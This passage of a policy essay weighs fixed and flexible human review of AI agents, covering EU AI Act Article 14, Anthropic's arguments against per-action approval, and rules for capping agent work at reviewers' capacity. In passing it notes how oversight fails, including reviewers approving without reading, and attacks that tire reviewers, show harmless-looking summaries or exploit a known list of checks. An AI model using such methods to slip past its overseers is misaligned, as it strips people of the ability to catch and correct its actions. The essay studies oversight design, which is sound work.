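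Another argument for fixed review points is that checks tend to disappear gradually, because each relaxation seems reasonable when nothing went wrong after the last one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites Anthropic's finding, in its documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, that greater autonomy makes casual oversight harder and gives users a reason to provide less of it. But Claude Code's old default of approving each action was also a fixed rule, and by June 2026 about half of the people who used Claude Code from the terminal had written an exception to it, so a fixed review point resists loosening only if the person it slows down can't switch it off.

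Finally, repeating the same check helps a supervisor decide whether to trust the agent with more. If the supervisor checks more when worried and less when busy, finding fewer errors may only mean that they looked less. A single pass-or-fail verdict at the end is not much better. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, found that such a verdict becomes less informative as tasks lengthen, and that researchers respond by scoring individual steps. That finding concerns training and testing agents, but a person who accepts or rejects a 128-hour job as a whole has the same problem. The survey also warns about using similar signals to train agents and to evaluate them. If a company trained its agents to pass its milestones, its reviewers would learn less from a pass.

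### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems but sets no frequency for checks. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, oversight must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". Providers must supply a system that lets its overseers understand its limits, monitor it, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system with a stop button or something similar.

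A company whose agent starts working alone for much longer probably has to change how it oversees the agent, because oversight has to match the level of autonomy. But the article doesn't equate more oversight with more checks, so better monitoring might be enough.

It does include one fixed check, for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This applies to every decision to act on a match, however many matches the system produces. EU or national law can waive the check as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a wrong match can do especially serious harm.

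The article doesn't apply yet. Under the original timetable, the duties for high-risk systems would have started on 2 August 2026, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) sets out the new dates, which became law on 27 July:

- 2 December 2027 for listed uses in areas such as employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement.
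- 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers.

Not every system in those areas counts as high-risk. An agent that ranks job applicants probably would, but one that fixes a shop's website probably wouldn't. So even after 2028, the article probably still won't cover most of the coding and research agents that OpenAI and Anthropic describe.

In the study by Hossain and colleagues, clearer prompts cut unsafe approvals by more than half. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, therefore goes too far in objecting that the law relies on human oversight although there is "no evidence that it actually works". The objection is stronger against the law's provision that overseers should be able to stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on the system. Awareness may not help much, since developers in the survey by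 Wu and colleagues who knew of a security or privacy problem with agents were more likely than others to approve actions without close review.

### Anthropic's case against mandates

In its February study, Anthropic advised policymakers that it was too early to mandate specific patterns of interaction. It said that requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anything safer. It proposed that rules focus instead on whether people can monitor an agent effectively and intervene.

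Anthropic makes the argument most fully in its March submission. It says that if a person has to approve every action, much of the efficiency disappears and they might as well do the task themselves. When an agent takes hundreds of actions in a session, people stop reading the approval prompts, and faster and cheaper models will leave even less time for review. Companies are also still trying out many designs, so a detailed rule could lock in one before anyone knows which is best. Anthropic would prefer governments to support shared tests, measurement and the exchange of information.

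The submission supports some fixed checks. Anthropic recommends that agents present a plan before acting and flag actions that are hard to undo, and it calls approval of individual actions "an important backstop". It also acknowledges weaknesses in its alternatives, since plan review works only while plans are short enough to read, and a model often can't see the circumstances that make an action serious.

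The evidence supports Anthropic's case against requiring human approval of every action, since its testers let most dangerous commands through. But few people propose such a rule. Mitchell and colleagues don't ask for it in their 2025 paper, and Article 14 mostly requires that people be able to understand, override and stop the system, which is close to Anthropic's test.

The February study is weaker support for advice about all agents. Anthropic says in a footnote that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test, compare and review the results before releasing them. Where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it, the move from approving to monitoring may be slower or take a different form. Medicine and finance are probably such fields, and a general rule would cover them too. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the question, since it sells the agents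 that a strict rule would slow down.

Being in a position to intervene is also not enough. OpenAI's staff could have stopped the test that set off an alert two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but they let it continue. OpenAI later adopted something closer to a fixed rule, under which staff should pause the activity unless they can quickly rule out a real problem. To turn Anthropic's principle into a rule, regulators would need figures for catch rates and detection delays, and neither company has published them for human review in ordinary work.

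Anthropic could reply that this is why measurement should come first. That is a fair argument for delaying detailed rules, but it leaves a gap until the measurements are done. In Anthropic's API sample, 80% of tool calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval. Anthropic expects the true share with direct human oversight to be lower, although some customers may have safeguards it can't see.

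Supporters of fixed review points have a good answer to the objection that checks take too much time, which is that fixed checks can be rare. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the median time for the clearest prompt was 33 seconds. At that rate, approving only the 0.8% of tool calls that appeared irreversible would take under five minutes per thousand calls, while approving all thousand would take more than nine hours.

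This calculation has limits. Claude estimated the 0.8% by looking at calls one at a time, and Mitchell and colleagues point out that steps that seem safe individually can combine into something harmful. Fewer prompts didn't make people more careful in Yan's study, so cutting prompts saves time but doesn't necessarily improve attention. Attackers could also exploit a known list of checks. Google DeepMind researchers cited in the Singapore report expect attacks designed to tire reviewers out or show them harmless-looking summaries.

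### Compromise rules

Most of the compromises keep checks fixed for consequential actions and flexible elsewhere. According to the Singapore report, Microsoft told the US government that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes apps in which a user can let Claude read their calendar without asking each time but require approval before it sends an invitation.

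*Agent-Native Applications* adds flexible reviews to the fixed ones. An agent can ask for help when it is uncertain, and the software coordinating the agents can call for a review if it detects unusual behaviour or rising costs. That software also decides whether an agent's question reaches a person. Because flexible reviews depend on the software's decisions, there is good reason for a person to write the list of fixed ones.

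Another compromise is to lengthen the interval between checks only when an agent's measured record justifies it. The Singapore report describes a move towards autonomy earned "through demonstrated performance", and says that governance frameworks haven't caught up with it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* suggests certificates that state how much autonomy an agent may have. Anthropic did something similar with its browser agent. It first gave the agent to about a thousand subscribers, then used what it learned to build further safeguards before offering it to all paying users.

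Even a record of 300 reviewed actions without a serious error shows only that the error rate is probably below 1%, or below 2% if the reviewers would have caught just half of the errors. With 32 large or unusual payments a month, the wholesaler's agent would need more than nine months to reach 300. The model would probably change before then, since Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 only three months after Opus 4.5.

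The wholesaler could carry over some of its trust to the new model, especially after running it on old cases. But rare, serious actions will seldom produce enough evidence to justify removing the check, while common, minor ones will produce it quickly. The square-root rule for checking intervals gives a rough idea of how far to space out checks on minor work, and they should become more frequent again if errors increase.

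A company could also limit the number of agents to what its staff can review. This rule doesn't seem to have a clear advocate, although Sun and colleagues warn that the volume and complexity of agents' work can exceed people's ability to follow it. The limit is simple to calculate:

agent-hours per day = minutes available for review ÷ minutes of review per agent-hour

With two hours a day for review and ten minutes per agent-hour, a person could supervise 12 agent-hours, about half of OpenAI's August average.

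The ten minutes is an assumption, and an agent that is only monitoring a training run may need much less. If only one company adopted the limit, it would get less work from its agents than its competitors would, and hurried staff could meet the limit by reading faster. It would be cheaper, and probably safer, to apply the limit only to agents that can affect other people or live systems. An agent that can't change anything outside its sandbox would then not count towards the limit, as long as someone reviews its result before using it.
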